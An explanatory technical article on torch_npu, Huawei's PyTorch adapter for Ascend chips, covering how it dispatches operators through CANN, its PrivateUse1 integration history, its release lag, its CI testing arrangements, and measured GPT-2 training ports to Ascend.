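# torch_npu: Huawei's PyTorch Adapter for Ascend AI Chips

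## What torch_npu is and how a PyTorch operation reaches an Ascend chip

torch_npu is an open-source plug-in through which PyTorch, the most widely used framework for building AI models, runs on Ascend chips, the AI accelerators of the Chinese company Huawei. Its official name is now TorchNPU. According to the documentation in Ascend's *TorchNPU*, Huawei merged two older names, torch_npu and Ascend Extension for PyTorch, into that one with release 26.1.0 in 2026. The package that users install and the module that they import still carry the old name.

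A PyTorch model is written as a series of operators, such as addition or matrix multiplication, that act on tensors (arrays of numbers). Each operator needs a kernel, a program compiled to carry it out on a particular kind of chip. PyTorch's best-supported accelerator is the Nvidia graphics processor (GPU), which programs use through Nvidia's CUDA software. Most of PyTorch's unit tests target CUDA devices or ordinary processors (CPUs), according to a PyTorch blog post about supporting other hardware. Even a fast rival chip is of little use to a lab whose code is all in PyTorch until someone supplies the missing kernels and connects them to the framework.

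### The chip and its software stack

Huawei's accelerators, which it calls neural processing units (NPUs), do the work that GPUs do in Nvidia systems but divide it differently inside the chip. *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (Yu, 2026) describes a compute core with a matrix unit, which Huawei calls a "cube", for dense multiplication and a vector unit for element-by-element work and sums. A memory-transfer engine moves data between the levels of on-device memory. According to *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (Zuo, Lin and colleagues, 2025), the Ascend 910, Huawei's flagship of 2024, joins two identical dies in one package, each with 24 cube cores and 48 vector cores. Triton-Ascend's *Triton Operator Development Guide* gives the same one-to-two ratio of cube cores to vector cores as the general pattern on Ascend cards.

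Programs reach the hardware through CANN (Compute Architecture for Neural Networks), Huawei's counterpart of CUDA. Zuo and colleagues divide it into three layers. The bottom layer, made up of the driver and firmware, initialises the chips, allocates their resources and schedules commands. The middle layer is a runtime that manages device memory and execution, and exposes these functions through an API called ACL. The top layer contains libraries, including a large package of ready-made kernels and HCCL, which handles communication between chips. Developers can add their own kernels in Ascend C, Huawei's kernel language. CANN also has a graph engine, which optimises a whole network of operators at once.

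torch_npu sits between PyTorch and CANN. It receives calls to the operators in ATen, PyTorch's built-in operator library, and turns them into CANN calls. A component named op-plugin contains the functions for individual operators, while the rest of torch_npu deals with memory, devices and the other services that PyTorch expects from an accelerator.

### One matrix multiplication, step by step

The quick-start example in Ascend's *TorchNPU*, the project's README, multiplies two random 2×2 matrices. With comments added and one import left out, it runs as follows:

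```python
import torch                  # also loads torch_npu, since version 2.5.1

x = torch.randn(2, 2).npu()   # created on the CPU, then copied to the NPU
y = torch.randn(2, 2).npu()
z = x.mm(y)                   # the multiplication
print(z)                      # brings the values back to the CPU
```

The line `x.mm(y)` calls the ATen operator `mm` without naming a chip. PyTorch's dispatcher chooses which code to run according to labels, called dispatch keys, that the tensors carry. One key stands for the device, and others stand for services that may have to act first. PyTorch's *Operator Registration* (2025) shows that the keys of a tensor on an Nvidia GPU include `CUDA`, `AutogradCUDA` and `AutocastCUDA`, in rising order of priority. A tensor on an Ascend NPU has the corresponding keys `PrivateUse1`, `AutogradPrivateUse1` and `AutocastPrivateUse1`. If the program has switched on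 mixed precision, the autocast code therefore runs first and may convert the inputs to a shorter number format. The autograd code runs next and records the operation if training will need its gradient. The call then reaches the function that torch_npu has registered for `mm` under `PrivateUse1`.

That function is in op-plugin, and Huawei (2023) published its source. It checks that both inputs are matrices and that the number of columns in the first equals the number of rows in the second. It also checks whether the installed CANN contains the operator `aclnnMm`. If so, the function allocates an empty result with as many rows as `x` and as many columns as `y`, and passes both inputs and the result to CANN. If `aclnnMm` is missing, the function uses an older family of CANN operators, except on chips that support only the newer family, where the program stops with an error. CANN has a separate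 operator for when the second matrix is in NZ, a special memory layout for weights.

op-plugin's operators call CANN through a macro, `EXEC_NPU_CMD`, which Huawei (2023) defined in a shared header file. The macro looks up two functions by name in CANN's library file, `libopapi.so`. The first, `aclnnMmGetWorkspaceSize`, returns the amount of scratch memory the multiplication needs and an "executor", an object that holds the prepared operation. The macro then allocates the memory and packages a call to the second function, `aclnnMm`, to run later. Because preparation takes CPU time, the macro first searches a cache for an identical earlier call, comparing the operator's name, its arguments and the stream, among other things. A match lets it skip the preparation, which saves time in training loops because they repeat the same operators thousands of times.

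The packaged call enters a task queue on the CPU side, and the Python program continues without waiting. CANN later takes the call in turn and places its kernel on a stream, an ordered queue of work for the NPU. The `TASK_QUEUE_ENABLE` setting controls how much work goes into the task queue, and level 2 adds the preparation step. Ascend's *Pipeline Optimization* recommends this level for "host bound" models, in which the chip idles because the CPU cannot issue operators fast enough, but warns that peak memory use may rise. Setting `ASCEND_LAUNCH_BLOCKING=1` turns off the task queue, which slows the program but helps a programmer find the line that caused an error.

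On the chip, the transfer engine moves the numbers to the cube unit, which computes each entry of the result as z<sub>ij</sub> = x<sub>i1</sub>y<sub>1j</sub> + x<sub>i2</sub>y<sub>2j</sub>. The Python call may return `z` before its values have been computed. Printing `z` makes the program wait for the values and copy all four back to the CPU. The output ends with `device='npu:0'`, which refers to the first NPU in the machine.

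### Registering an operator in a shared slot

A backend, meaning the code that supports one kind of device, connects a function to the dispatcher with a short registration block. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Cold-Start Drafting and Continual Refining*, print a complete example for the function tanh, which their AI agent EvoKernel wrote. The part that faces PyTorch comes down to this, with names changed:

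```cpp
at::Tensor npu_tanh(const at::Tensor& input) {
    auto output = at::empty_like(input);            // reserve memory
    EXEC_NPU_CMD(aclnnTanhCustom, input, output);   // queue the CANN call
    return output;
}

TORCH_LIBRARY_IMPL(myops, PrivateUse1, lib) {
    lib.impl("tanh_custom", &npu_tanh);             // fill the slot
}
```

The last block of code makes PyTorch run `npu_tanh` when a program calls `tanh_custom` from the library `myops` on a `PrivateUse1` tensor. For a standard operator, the library name would be `aten`. The arithmetic is all in the Ascend C kernel, which is much longer. That kernel divides the input among at most 32 blocks. Each block copies in up to 8,192 numbers at a time, computes their tanh on the vector unit and copies the results out. It starts fetching the next piece before computing the current one, so that transfer and arithmetic can overlap.

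Huawei's developers generate some of the registration code automatically. The op-plugin developer guide, *API适配开发流程* ("API adaptation workflow"), describes a configuration file that lists each operator's signature and the PyTorch versions in which it is available, from 1.11 to 2.13. If a CANN operator matches the PyTorch one exactly and only the output needs allocating, a generator can produce the code that connects them from a few lines of configuration.

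PyTorch directs new outside devices to the `PrivateUse1` dispatch key because dispatch keys are scarce. It stores a tensor's keys as a 64-bit mask, one bit per key, which a processor can combine and search very quickly. This allows only about 64 distinct keys, which must also cover memory layouts, automatic differentiation and other functions. According to *Facilitating New Backend Integration by PrivateUse1* (2023), the project once reserved three private slots for prototypes, after which a hardware maker could apply for its own key, as CUDA has. As more manufacturers arrived, there were too few keys to continue this. `PrivateUse1` became complete enough for a full backend with PyTorch 2.1.

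Two backends that use the same slot cannot run in the same program, though in practice few people combine, say, an Ascend NPU with another outside accelerator. Users rarely see the slot's internal name because a backend can rename it. torch_npu renames it "npu", so a program can write `npu:0` instead of `privateuse1:0`.

### What a backend supplies besides operators

PyTorch has more than 3,500 built-in operators, counting variants, but a backend for a new device can start with very few. PyTorch lists twelve as essential, nearly all of them for creating, copying, resizing and viewing tensors. For the rest, the backend can register a fallback that moves the data to the CPU, runs the operator there and returns the result, so the model works but runs slowly.

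PyTorch programs often request device memory, so torch_npu, like the CUDA backend, has a caching allocator that keeps freed blocks for reuse. *Ascend Environment Variables*, from the documentation of the model-training framework VeOmni, describes an option that lets the allocator extend existing blocks later. This reduces fragmentation, in which free memory is scattered in pieces too small to use. PyTorch also requires a backend to have a "device guard", which handles streams and switching between NPUs, and a random number generator that runs on the device.

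PyTorch computes the gradients for training by automatic differentiation, and it already stores the gradient rule for each standard operator, so torch_npu doesn't have to supply these rules. For Z = XY, if G is the gradient of the training loss with respect to Z, the gradients for X and Y are GY<sup>T</sup> and X<sup>T</sup>G. These are two more matrix multiplications, so a backend that can transpose and multiply can also differentiate `mm`. For custom operators, which exist only in torch_npu, Huawei's developers have to write a backward function and link it to the operator in a separate file. Mixed precision, the use of 16-bit numbers where full precision is unnecessary, needs its own registrations under `AutocastPrivateUse1`, along with functions that report which number formats the chip supports.

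Large models run on many chips, which have to exchange data constantly. PyTorch uses the NCCL library for this on Nvidia systems and HCCL on Ascend systems. torch_npu offers operations such as AllReduce, which combines values from every chip (by adding up gradients, for example) and gives every chip the result, and AllGather, which collects pieces of a tensor from all chips onto each of them. These operations underlie PyTorch's own tools for distributed training, such as FSDP2, which splits a model's parameters across devices.

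### Eager mode and compiled mode

The traced multiplication ran in eager mode, in which PyTorch executes operators one by one as the Python program reaches them. Eager mode is convenient for research because a programmer can stop the program anywhere and inspect a value. But every operator passes separately through the dispatcher and the queues. For example, tanh(2x + 1) runs as three kernels, and each of the first two writes its result to memory just so the next can read it back.

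In compiled mode, PyTorch captures many operators as a graph before running them, and a compiler fuses them into fewer kernels. For tanh(2x + 1), a single fused kernel can read x once and write the answer once. Users request this mode with `torch.compile`, and torch_npu has supported a graph mode since version 2.6.0. A related technique, graph capture, leaves the kernels unchanged but records the sequence of launches so the CPU doesn't have to issue each one again. Nvidia's version is CUDA Graph and Huawei's is ACL Graph. In the language-model serving software that Yu examined, operators and tensor shapes that the captured graph doesn't cover fall back to eager execution. Release 26.1.0 added a way to fuse operators in eager mode too, without building a graph.

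### Installation and changes to a CUDA script

A user installs the NPU driver and firmware, then CANN, then PyTorch, then torch_npu. The PyTorch package in the README's instructions is the ordinary CPU build, with no CUDA in it, because torch_npu brings the accelerator support. The versions have to fit together, and Twinkle's *NPU (Ascend) Quick Start Guide*, written for users of another training framework, insists that PyTorch and torch_npu match exactly. The two sets of instructions give these combinations:

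| Component | Ascend | Twinkle |
|---|---|---|
| Driver and firmware | version that fits the hardware | latest recommended |
| CANN | 9.1.0 | 8.5.1 or higher |
| PyTorch | 2.12.0 | 2.7.1 |
| torch_npu | 2.12.0 | 2.7.1 |

The newest torch_npu package is 2.14.0, for Linux on x86 or ARM processors and Python 3.10 to 3.14. Each torch_npu release must be strictly matched to a PyTorch version because it is compiled code that plugs into PyTorch's internal interfaces, and operator signatures change between PyTorch releases. It also needs a matching CANN version because it looks up CANN functions by name at runtime, and an older CANN may lack one it needs.

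The Python code itself changes little if it uses only standard operators. Most edits replace one device name with another:

```python
# Nvidia GPU
model.to("cuda:0")
torch.cuda.synchronize()
torch.distributed.init_process_group("nccl")

# Ascend NPU
model.to("npu:0")
torch.npu.synchronize()
torch.distributed.init_process_group("hccl")
```

Since version 2.5.1 even the line `import torch_npu` is optional, because PyTorch finds and loads installed device plug-ins when it starts. Ascend still recommends the explicit import to make sure the device initialises. Labs that have written their own optimised CUDA kernels have to rewrite them for the NPU because, as Zheng and colleagues point out, Ascend chips have a different memory hierarchy and instruction set.

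## From a patched copy of PyTorch to a tested outside backend

Huawei first added Ascend support to PyTorch by modifying PyTorch's source code. It opened a public repository on Gitee, a Chinese code-hosting site, in June 2021. Its patch for PyTorch 1.5 compiled Huawei's source files into ATen and changed parts of the dispatcher. Developers applied the patch to a copy of the PyTorch source and then built the whole framework. Such a patch fits only one version of PyTorch, so Huawei had to redo the changes to support each new release. Ascend dates its support for PyTorch 1.5 to 29 July 2021, when that version was 15 months old. Support for 1.8.1 followed in April 2022.

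By PyTorch 1.11, Huawei had separated its code from the framework. The instructions for that version tell users to install an unmodified `torch` 1.11.0 package and then torch_npu. Huawei issued two beta versions and dates the full launch to April 2023. The plug-in no longer had to replace any of PyTorch's files, but it could do only what PyTorch's extension points allowed, and these were still incomplete.

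### The request for a dispatch key

Huawei also proposed adding dispatch keys to PyTorch for its chips alone, in pull request 75863, "Add new keys for Ascend NPU". A pull request is a set of changes that a project's maintainers can accept or refuse. In a forum post, *Registering a new 'NPU' device type to PyTorch*, Huawei's developers asked the maintainers to review the pull request soon. They described the NPU as a normal PyTorch device, like a CPU or GPU, and called the registration very important for their extension.

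PyTorch did not adopt the keys, and torch_npu still uses the shared slot, `PrivateUse1`. PyTorch's guide to that slot gives two general reasons for steering new backends away from keys of their own: keys are in short supply, and adding a backend this way requires changes to many PyTorch files. Both reasons apply to Huawei's proposal and probably explain why it failed, but the guide doesn't mention the proposal. The policy has since become stricter, and according to PyTorch's current documentation, all later accelerators are, in theory, expected to share `PrivateUse1`.

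### Turning a prototype slot into a full backend

Before version 2.1, `PrivateUse1` was a poor substitute for a dedicated key because it lacked support in several modules, including storage, mixed precision and distributed training. PyTorch counts more than 100 pull requests in the effort to bring it up to the standard of CUDA's key. They also covered automatic differentiation, data loading, quantization and saving checkpoints. PyTorch calls the work collaborative but doesn't say how much of it Huawei did.

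A forum thread, *Improve the extension with `PrivateUse1` for custom device*, shows what this involved for the gradient scaler, a tool for training with 16-bit numbers. Very small gradients can round to zero in 16 bits, so the scaler multiplies the training loss by a factor s, which makes every gradient s times larger. It then divides the gradients by s before updating the model. If a gradient has overflowed, the scaler skips the update and lowers s.

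This procedure is much the same on any chip, yet PyTorch kept the code in a CUDA folder, `torch/cuda/amp`. A contributor, heidongxianhua, proposed moving the general part to `torch/amp` and letting each device override the rest. A maintainer, albanD, agreed on condition that existing programs kept working. According to the thread, another developer had tried to clean up the related autocast code but gave up after tests failed. Much of the campaign seems to have consisted of finding code tied to CUDA for no technical reason and making it general without breaking anything for Nvidia users.

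Maintainers also needed a way to notice when a change broke `PrivateUse1`, since most of them have no Ascend chip to test on. PyTorch added OpenReg, a simulated accelerator that runs on an ordinary CPU but registers through `PrivateUse1` as an outside device would. Tests on OpenReg can catch a break in the shared interface, but not a faulty Ascend kernel or a change that affects only Huawei's own code.

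OpenReg also serves as sample code. Developers who wanted to write a backend had previously looked to torch_npu. A contributor to *find_package(Torch REQUIRED) fails* called it the most extensive end-to-end example, while another developer, in *Any simple example about the new way to register custom device*, found it good but too complicated to learn from. OpenReg is now the reference for PyTorch's integration guide, and IBM has used it in building a `PrivateUse1` backend for its Spyre accelerator.

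Automatic loading, which torch_npu has had since version 2.5.1, took a much smaller change. An installed Python package can advertise a function under a named "entry point". torch_npu does so in its setup file:

```python
entry_points={
    'torch.backends': ['torch_npu = torch_npu:_autoload'],
}
```

When a program imports PyTorch, the framework looks for packages listed under `torch.backends` and calls the function each one specifies. PyTorch therefore needs no list of approved devices, and any other manufacturer can use the same mechanism.

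### Membership and the working group

Huawei joined the PyTorch Foundation, the neutral body that oversees the project, as a premier member on 17 October 2023, the same month PyTorch 2.1 came out. The PyTorch Foundation (2023) gave it one seat on the governing board, which went to Fred Li, the head of Huawei's open-source team for computing. The board sets policies, bylaws and the foundation's overall direction, but a seat doesn't carry the right to merge code into PyTorch.

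The technical discussion takes place in the Accelerator Integration Working Group, which Huawei helped to start. The group aims to make outside accelerators easier to integrate, improve the mechanism they use and build reliable testing for them. Its repository holds shared test workflows and a table showing which benchmark models run on the NPU and which fail.

Huawei is no longer the only Chinese chip company involved. In September 2026 the chip designer Cambricon joined the foundation as a platinum member, along with Alibaba Cloud, and each received a board seat. According to the Linux Foundation's *Alibaba Cloud, Ant Group, Cambricon and Huawei Come Together in Shanghai* (2026), Cambricon is also working on the parts of PyTorch that should be independent of any one device. Huawei's domestic competitors can therefore also use the improvements it helps make to `PrivateUse1`.

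### Releases in 2026 and the lag behind PyTorch

torch_npu has two sets of version numbers. A package such as 2.12.0 takes its number from the PyTorch version it fits, while a release such as 26.1.0 covers packages for several PyTorch versions. Ascend's *torch-npu 2.14.0* (2026) dates release 26.0.0 to 30 April 2026. It added support for PyTorch 2.10 and Python 3.13, and extended support for DTensor, PyTorch's type for tensors split across devices.

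Huawei announced new naming rules in June and applied them in release 26.1.0 that summer. That release also added support for the Ascend 950DT, a newer chip, and for PyTorch's stable binary interface. PyTorch offers this interface so that developers can compile an extension once and use it with several PyTorch versions. But torch_npu itself must still match the PyTorch version.

Huawei uploaded torch_npu 2.13.0 and 2.14.0 to PyPI, the public index of Python packages, on 15 October 2026. On the same day it uploaded updated packages for five older PyTorch versions, going back to 2.7.1. These updates matter to labs, which often stay on an old version for the length of a project. They also show how much maintenance an outside backend requires when PyTorch changes every few months.

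Huawei usually publishes a torch_npu release candidate, or trial version, soon after a new PyTorch version, and a stable package much later. PyTorch's *About the Release Announcements category* dates PyTorch 2.7.1 to 4 June 2025, and PyTorch (2026) announced 2.12 on 13 May 2026. The table compares the PyTorch release dates for these two versions and three in between with the torch_npu dates on PyPI.

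| Version | PyTorch release | First torch_npu candidate | Stable torch_npu | Lag of stable version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.7.1 | 4 June 2025 | 10 June 2025 | 30 October 2025 | 148 days |
| 2.8.0 | 6 August 2025 | 12 August 2025 | 30 October 2025 | 85 days |
| 2.9.0 | 15 October 2025 | 16 October 2025 | 19 January 2026 | 96 days |
| 2.10.0 | 21 January 2026 | 22 January 2026 | 6 May 2026 | 105 days |
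| 2.12.0 | 13 May 2026 | 14 May 2026 | 27 July 2026 | 75 days |

TorchNPU's *Support Description* dates some of these stable releases up to six days earlier, which hardly changes the result. A lab can try a new PyTorch version on Ascend within a week, but it waits two and a half to five months for a stable package. The lag has not shrunk steadily, although the latest release in the table has the shortest.

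Huawei's engineers have a more ambitious target of delivering stable releases within 30 days of PyTorch's own. The programme for PyTorch's October 2026 conference describes a talk by Jiahao Chen and Jiahao Tan of Huawei on how an outside backend can do this (PyTorch, 2026). No release in the table came close. Version 2.13.0 almost certainly missed the target as well, since its stable package came 64 days after its first candidate. The engineers' method relies on reusing PyTorch's tests and learning about harmful changes before PyTorch merges them.

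### The cross-repository relay

torch_npu's code remains outside the main PyTorch repository. PyTorch's maintainers can therefore merge a change that breaks it without seeing any failure in their own tests. Until 2026 PyTorch had no standard way to warn outside projects of such changes or to collect their results. Developers of a backend had to keep checking for changes or start their tests by hand.

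The Cross-Repository CI Relay fills this gap. CI (continuous integration) means testing software automatically whenever someone changes it. According to PyTorch's *Introducing Cross-Repository CI Relay*, GitHub notifies a relay server when a developer opens or updates a pull request in PyTorch. The server checks that the notice is genuine, reads a list of approved outside repositories and sends the details to all of them at once. Each repository can then fetch the proposed version of PyTorch, build its backend against it and run tests on its own hardware. Backends allowed to report results send one message when a test job starts and another when it finishes, and the results appear on PyTorch's test dashboard.

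What a backend may do depends on its level:

| Level | What the backend can do |
|---|---|
| L1 | Receive notice of changes and test them privately |
| L2 | Also show its results on PyTorch's dashboard |
| L3 | Also show a result on the pull request itself when a maintainer adds a label; a failure does not stop the merge |
| L4 | Test every pull request automatically; a failure blocks the merge |

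According to PyTorch's *CI Integration* (2026), only L1 was operating in May 2026. However, PyTorch's introduction to the relay describes L2 reporting as working and L3 and L4 as reserved for the future.

Ascend takes part in the relay. Its repository contains a workflow that starts when PyTorch sends such a notice, and Huawei's developers have added debugging output to it. In the conference programme, two Red Hat engineers report that using the relay with backends for Ascend and RISC-V, an open processor design, cut the time needed to detect a break from days to minutes. PyTorch's guide and introduction do not give Ascend's level, but it must be L1 or L2 because L3 and L4 are not open yet. At either level, an Ascend failure cannot stop a change from entering PyTorch.

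L4 would change that, but the PyTorch developers discussing the design expect few backends to reach it. *Adding L1-L4 design to RFC-0050* (can-gaa-hou, 2026) sets out the four levels in detail. In the discussion, one reviewer worried that tests on machines outside PyTorch's control could halt work on the whole project. Other contributors replied that L4 would depend on reliable tests, wide use and the PyTorch maintainers' own commitment to the backend. One said L4 was effectively the same as having the code in the main repository, and expected most accelerators to stop at L3. Meeting the technical requirements, which Huawei can do by itself, would therefore not be enough for torch_npu to reach L4.

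### What a test result proves

The relay verifies who reports a result, but not whether the result is correct. Each report carries a signed token that proves which repository sent it, and the server rejects duplicates and reports on changes it never announced. But the backend reports its own test outcome, which the relay labels "untrusted" when passing it on. PyTorch acknowledges that a compromised maintainer of an outside repository could report a failed run as a success. For now, the damage would be limited to a false entry on the dashboard, and PyTorch could remove the repository from its list. PyTorch plans to compare reports with GitHub's records of test runs, but this would not show whether the tests were demanding enough.

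A backend's developers largely choose those tests themselves. PyTorch's test suite can generate versions of many of its tests for a new device, and can check an operator by comparing its results on the accelerator with those on a CPU. albanD, the maintainer from the gradient-scaler discussion, explains how to set this up in *Testing in PrivateUse1 for out-of-tree PyTorch Backends*. The sample code also lets developers skip a test or mark its failure as expected. This is sensible for a chip that lacks, say, a particular number format, but a run with no reported failures can still include many skipped tests and expected failures.

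albanD wanted a standard suite that every backend would run, and wrote that it did not yet exist. PyTorch's developers would first have to agree how much numerical error is acceptable, how many of the 3,000 or more operators count as good coverage, and how well a backend must support projects outside PyTorch. They would also need an independent party to check the results. Without those decisions, the relay can show that a change in PyTorch has broken something that used to work on Ascend, but a pass does not certify the backend as complete or correct.

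### The "additional platform" listing

In the Linux Foundation's September 2026 announcement, Fred Li said that Ascend had become "the first additional platform in PyTorch". The phrase refers to a listing on PyTorch's website. The main installation page, *Get Started*, offers versions for CUDA, AMD's ROCm software and CPUs, and sends owners of other hardware to a second *Get Started* page, titled "Additional Platforms". That page was live by late July 2026 and describes its contents as coming from "partners and community members".

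A preview of PyTorch's *Additional Platforms Integration Guide* lists the conditions a manufacturer must meet. The manufacturer must have public builds for PyTorch, both stable and nightly (rebuilt each day from the latest code), and keep them up to date with new PyTorch versions. It must also support Linux and provide thorough documentation and a place where users can get help. To apply, it submits an installation command and a short guide through the website's repository. The conditions don't include a minimum number of operators or a test score.

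*Installing on Ascend NPU*, a June 2026 draft of the Ascend entry, gives commands that install ordinary PyTorch and then `torch-npu`, but none for a nightly version. It covers the Ascend 910B, 910C and 310P, and directs users with problems to Huawei's issue tracker on GitHub. According to Li, Ascend is now listed, which makes the plug-in easier to find and gives it some recognition from the PyTorch project. Huawei still writes the code, builds the packages and is responsible for their faults.

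Li also described a goal of "native development, native release, native distribution". He did not define these terms, but the current arrangement does not fit any ordinary meaning of them. Huawei develops torch_npu in its own repository, now on the Chinese site GitCode with a copy on GitHub. Its stable versions come out months after PyTorch's, and users download them as a separate package. Native release and distribution would presumably mean that an Ascend build appeared on the same day as the CUDA build and on the same installation page. PyTorch's maintainers would have to agree to that and share responsibility when an Ascend build failed.

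## Operator coverage and maturity: the documentation and two measured ports

Whether torch_npu "covers" an operator depends on what the user needs the operator to do. At a minimum, the plug-in has a function for the operator and a call to it runs on the chip. Programmers usually also need the operator to accept the data types and tensor shapes that PyTorch allows, and to return correct results. In a large model, it may also have to work in compiled mode, with tensors split across chips, and alongside the model's other features. Huawei's documentation covers basic support broadly but covers these combinations much less.

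### What the support lists record

Ascend's *原生API支持清单* ("list of supported native APIs") has tables for 60 areas of PyTorch, including basic tensor functions, Fourier transforms, distributed training and quantization. Each row is an API, meaning a function or class that a programmer calls. An API may run several operators or none, so the rows don't correspond one to one with operators.

The table for neural-network layers, *torch.nn*, has one column for whether Ascend supports an API and another for limits. A "yes" with no limit means the API works as it does in standard PyTorch. All of the first 16 rows have a "yes", but nine also have a limit, nearly always the note "supports fp32" (32-bit floating-point numbers). The note probably records the format that Huawei tested rather than a restriction in the code, because it also appears beside `Module.children`, which only lists the parts of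 a model and does no arithmetic. If it were a restriction, it would rule out the 16-bit formats in which labs train most large models. Counting the yeses and noes would therefore be a poor way to measure coverage.

Huawei keeps a separate list for compiled mode, the *支持入图的API清单* ("list of APIs supported in graphs"), which has 177 entries for release 26.0.0. More than 50 functions appear twice, once under `torch` and once as a tensor method, so about 120 are distinct. Eleven are custom operators, including a fused version of attention, the step in which a language model relates each token (a word or part of a word) to others. The list includes most of what an ordinary language model needs, such as matrix multiplication, softmax, layer normalisation and the update step of the AdamW optimizer. It has no Fourier transforms and little linear algebra beyond matrix products.

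That is a small fraction of PyTorch's 3,500 or so operators, but the list contains only the APIs that Huawei has verified. Others may compile too, but Huawei advises using them with caution. Ascend's *支持DTensor的API清单* lists the APIs verified for tensors split across devices and gives the same advice about the rest. The two lists were verified separately, so an API on both may still fail when a program compiles a model and splits its tensors at the same time.

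### Where partial support shows up

The compiled-mode list includes `index_put`, the operator behind `x[i] = v`, which writes new values into chosen positions of a tensor. But in Ascend's tests for PyTorch 2.12, it failed when `x` held complex numbers. torch_npu passed the call on correctly, but CANN's function `aclnnIndexPutImpl` returned an error because it supports neither of the two complex formats in the test. Most language models never need index assignment on complex numbers, but programs for signal processing or physics might.

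In other cases the limit was in torch_npu. On the newer Ascend 950 chips, Huawei's communication library can combine 64-bit floating-point numbers from several chips, but a check in torch_npu rejected them until a developer extended the check to accept them. Another fix was to a tool that automatically redirects CUDA calls to the NPU. The tool converted device numbers given as a Python list but ignored those given as a tuple.

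The complex-number failure came to light because it was blocking an unrelated change. To let that change through, a Huawei developer switched off seven failing groups of tests:

| Tests | Cause of failure |
|---|---|
| Two groups for custom scheduling operators | A package was missing from the test machine |
| Pipeline training | PyTorch's scheduling class lacked a method that the test called |
| Module hooks | The wording of a PyTorch error message did not match |
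| Custom attention operator | NPU and CPU results differed by more than the tolerance |
| Sharing tensors between processes | The tensor had different values after the transfer |
| Index assignment | CANN does not accept complex numbers |

Four of the seven groups failed for reasons mostly unrelated to the chip's arithmetic. The last three rows matter more to users, because a wrong value in a tensor can spoil a training run without stopping it. Disabling the tests did not fix those faults. Another change adjusted the tolerance of a long-failing test, so whether a test passes also depends on how much error Huawei's developers accept.

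### A daily run of PyTorch's own tests

Since May 2026 Huawei has had an automatic system for running PyTorch's full test suite on Ascend every day. According to kerer-sk's *workflow触发上游pytorch全量用例测试*, the system downloads PyTorch's source, applies Huawei's patches to the tests and builds torch_npu. It then divides the tests into seven batches by default, two for distributed training and five for everything else, and runs them on machines with 16 NPUs. Each batch may take up to 20 hours. Unlike this daily system, the cross-repository relay reacts to individual changes in PyTorch.

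The system's final report includes a pass rate, but neither kerer-sk's description nor the project's README gives a figure. As with results sent through the relay, the rate could be high even if many tests were skipped, because the system has an exclusion list. Huawei's patches may also change what a test requires.

The README is also unclear about whether Huawei considers torch_npu ready for production. Ascend describes extensive support for PyTorch's APIs "covering mainstream AI scenarios", and Huawei issues stable releases. But a disclaimer near the end reads: "This plugin is for debugging and development purposes only." The next sentence makes users responsible for the security of their commands and data, so the disclaimer is probably meant to limit Huawei's liability rather than to assess the software. Two outside attempts to run demanding programs give a better idea of torch_npu's maturity.

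### Training: a GPT-2 speed contest

In *TrainBridge*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) moved programs from Modded-NanoGPT, a GPU speed contest, to Ascend chips. Contestants train a small GPT-2 language model on eight Nvidia H100 GPUs until its validation loss, a measure of error on text held back from training, falls below 3.28. Each faster program becomes a new record. The researchers ran 27 of the first 50 records on eight Ascend 910C chips with torch_npu 2.7.1.post2 and CANN 8.5.0.

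They kept each program's training schedule and settings, and the NPU version had to reach the target loss at the same training step as the original. All 27 did. This is good evidence that the operators in these programs are accurate enough for training, though a small error in one operator might not show up in the loss.

Speed was a bigger problem. The researchers timed Record 50, the latest in their sample, in three forms:

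| Version of Record 50 | Training time | Relative to compiled GPU version |
|---|---|---|
| GPU, compiled mode | 128 s | 1.00 |
| GPU, eager mode | 338 s | 2.64 |
| NPU, first port | 563 s | 4.40 |

They could not get the NPU version to compile and run from end to end. The eager GPU time makes it possible to split the gap between the chips into two factors:

563/128 = (338/128) × (563/338), or 4.40 ≈ 2.64 × 1.67

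The factor of 2.64 is the benefit of compilation on the GPU, and 1.67 is the gap between the first NPU port and the GPU when neither uses compilation. On a log scale, missing compilation accounts for about two thirds of the total gap of 4.40 (ln 2.64 / ln 4.40 ≈ 0.66).

Some of the remaining factor of 1.67 comes from the hardware. Chen and colleagues put the 910C's peak speed in 16-bit matrix arithmetic at about 76% of the H100's. A program limited only by that arithmetic would take 1/0.76, or 1.32, times as long on the 910C. This leaves a factor of about 1.27 for everything else, such as slower kernels, memory traffic, communication between chips and delays in issuing work.

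This split is only a rough guide, partly because it depends on the method of calculation. In seconds, compilation saves 210 on the GPU, slightly less than half of the 435-second gap. If it sped up the NPU version by the same factor of 2.64, it would save 350 seconds, but there is no fully compiled NPU run to test this. The contestants also wrote Record 50 with compilation in mind, so its eager version may be slower than a program designed for eager mode. The NPU time may not be a pure eager time either, since the researchers describe their NPU programs as partially compiled. Real programs also rarely reach a chip's peak speed.

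One operation in Record 50 shifts half of the features in each attention "key" (the vector that other tokens are compared with) by one token. It assigns one slice of a tensor to an overlapping slice, which produces a series of copies on the NPU. The GPU compiler can remove these copies by rewriting the assignment and fusing it with other work. An AI agent wrote an equivalent expression for the NPU without the overlapping update, which cut the operation's time from 2.604 to 0.508 milliseconds.

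TrainBridge applies the same idea to whole programs. An AI agent compares the eager and compiled GPU versions to see what the compiler has removed, fused or rearranged, then looks for the same inefficiency in the NPU program and rewrites the code. It then measures the new program and works on whatever is still slow. In three 12-hour trials on Record 50, TrainBridge brought the average time down to 283 seconds. A general coding agent using the same AI model, but without the GPU comparison or the structured measurements, reached 419 seconds.

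Across the 27 records, with up to 18 hours of tuning for each, average NPU time fell from 4.0 to 2.0 times GPU time. A selection of the results shows how much the gap varied:

| Record | GPU | First NPU port | Tuned NPU version | NPU/GPU ratio, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,884 s | 3,696 s | 2,337 s | 2.0 → 1.2 |
| 5 | 912 s | 2,531 s | 1,357 s | 2.8 → 1.5 |
| 10 | 468 s | 2,038 s | 962 s | 4.4 → 2.1 |
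| 17 | 214 s | 1,183 s | 458 s | 5.5 → 2.1 |
| 50 | 128 s | 563 s | 257 s | 4.4 → 2.0 |

The early records lost much less when ported than most later ones, probably because contestants kept adding optimisations for Nvidia's chips and compiler, many of which a direct port loses. A lab with plain PyTorch code might therefore see a smaller initial gap than one that has spent months tuning its code for GPUs.

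Four other training programs support this to some extent: two image classifiers, a small Qwen3 language model and a model that combines images and text. Their first ports took 2.8 times as long as the GPU versions on average, and tuning reduced this to 1.5 times. The speedups from tuning ranged from 1.25 times for one image classifier to 2.22 times for the other.

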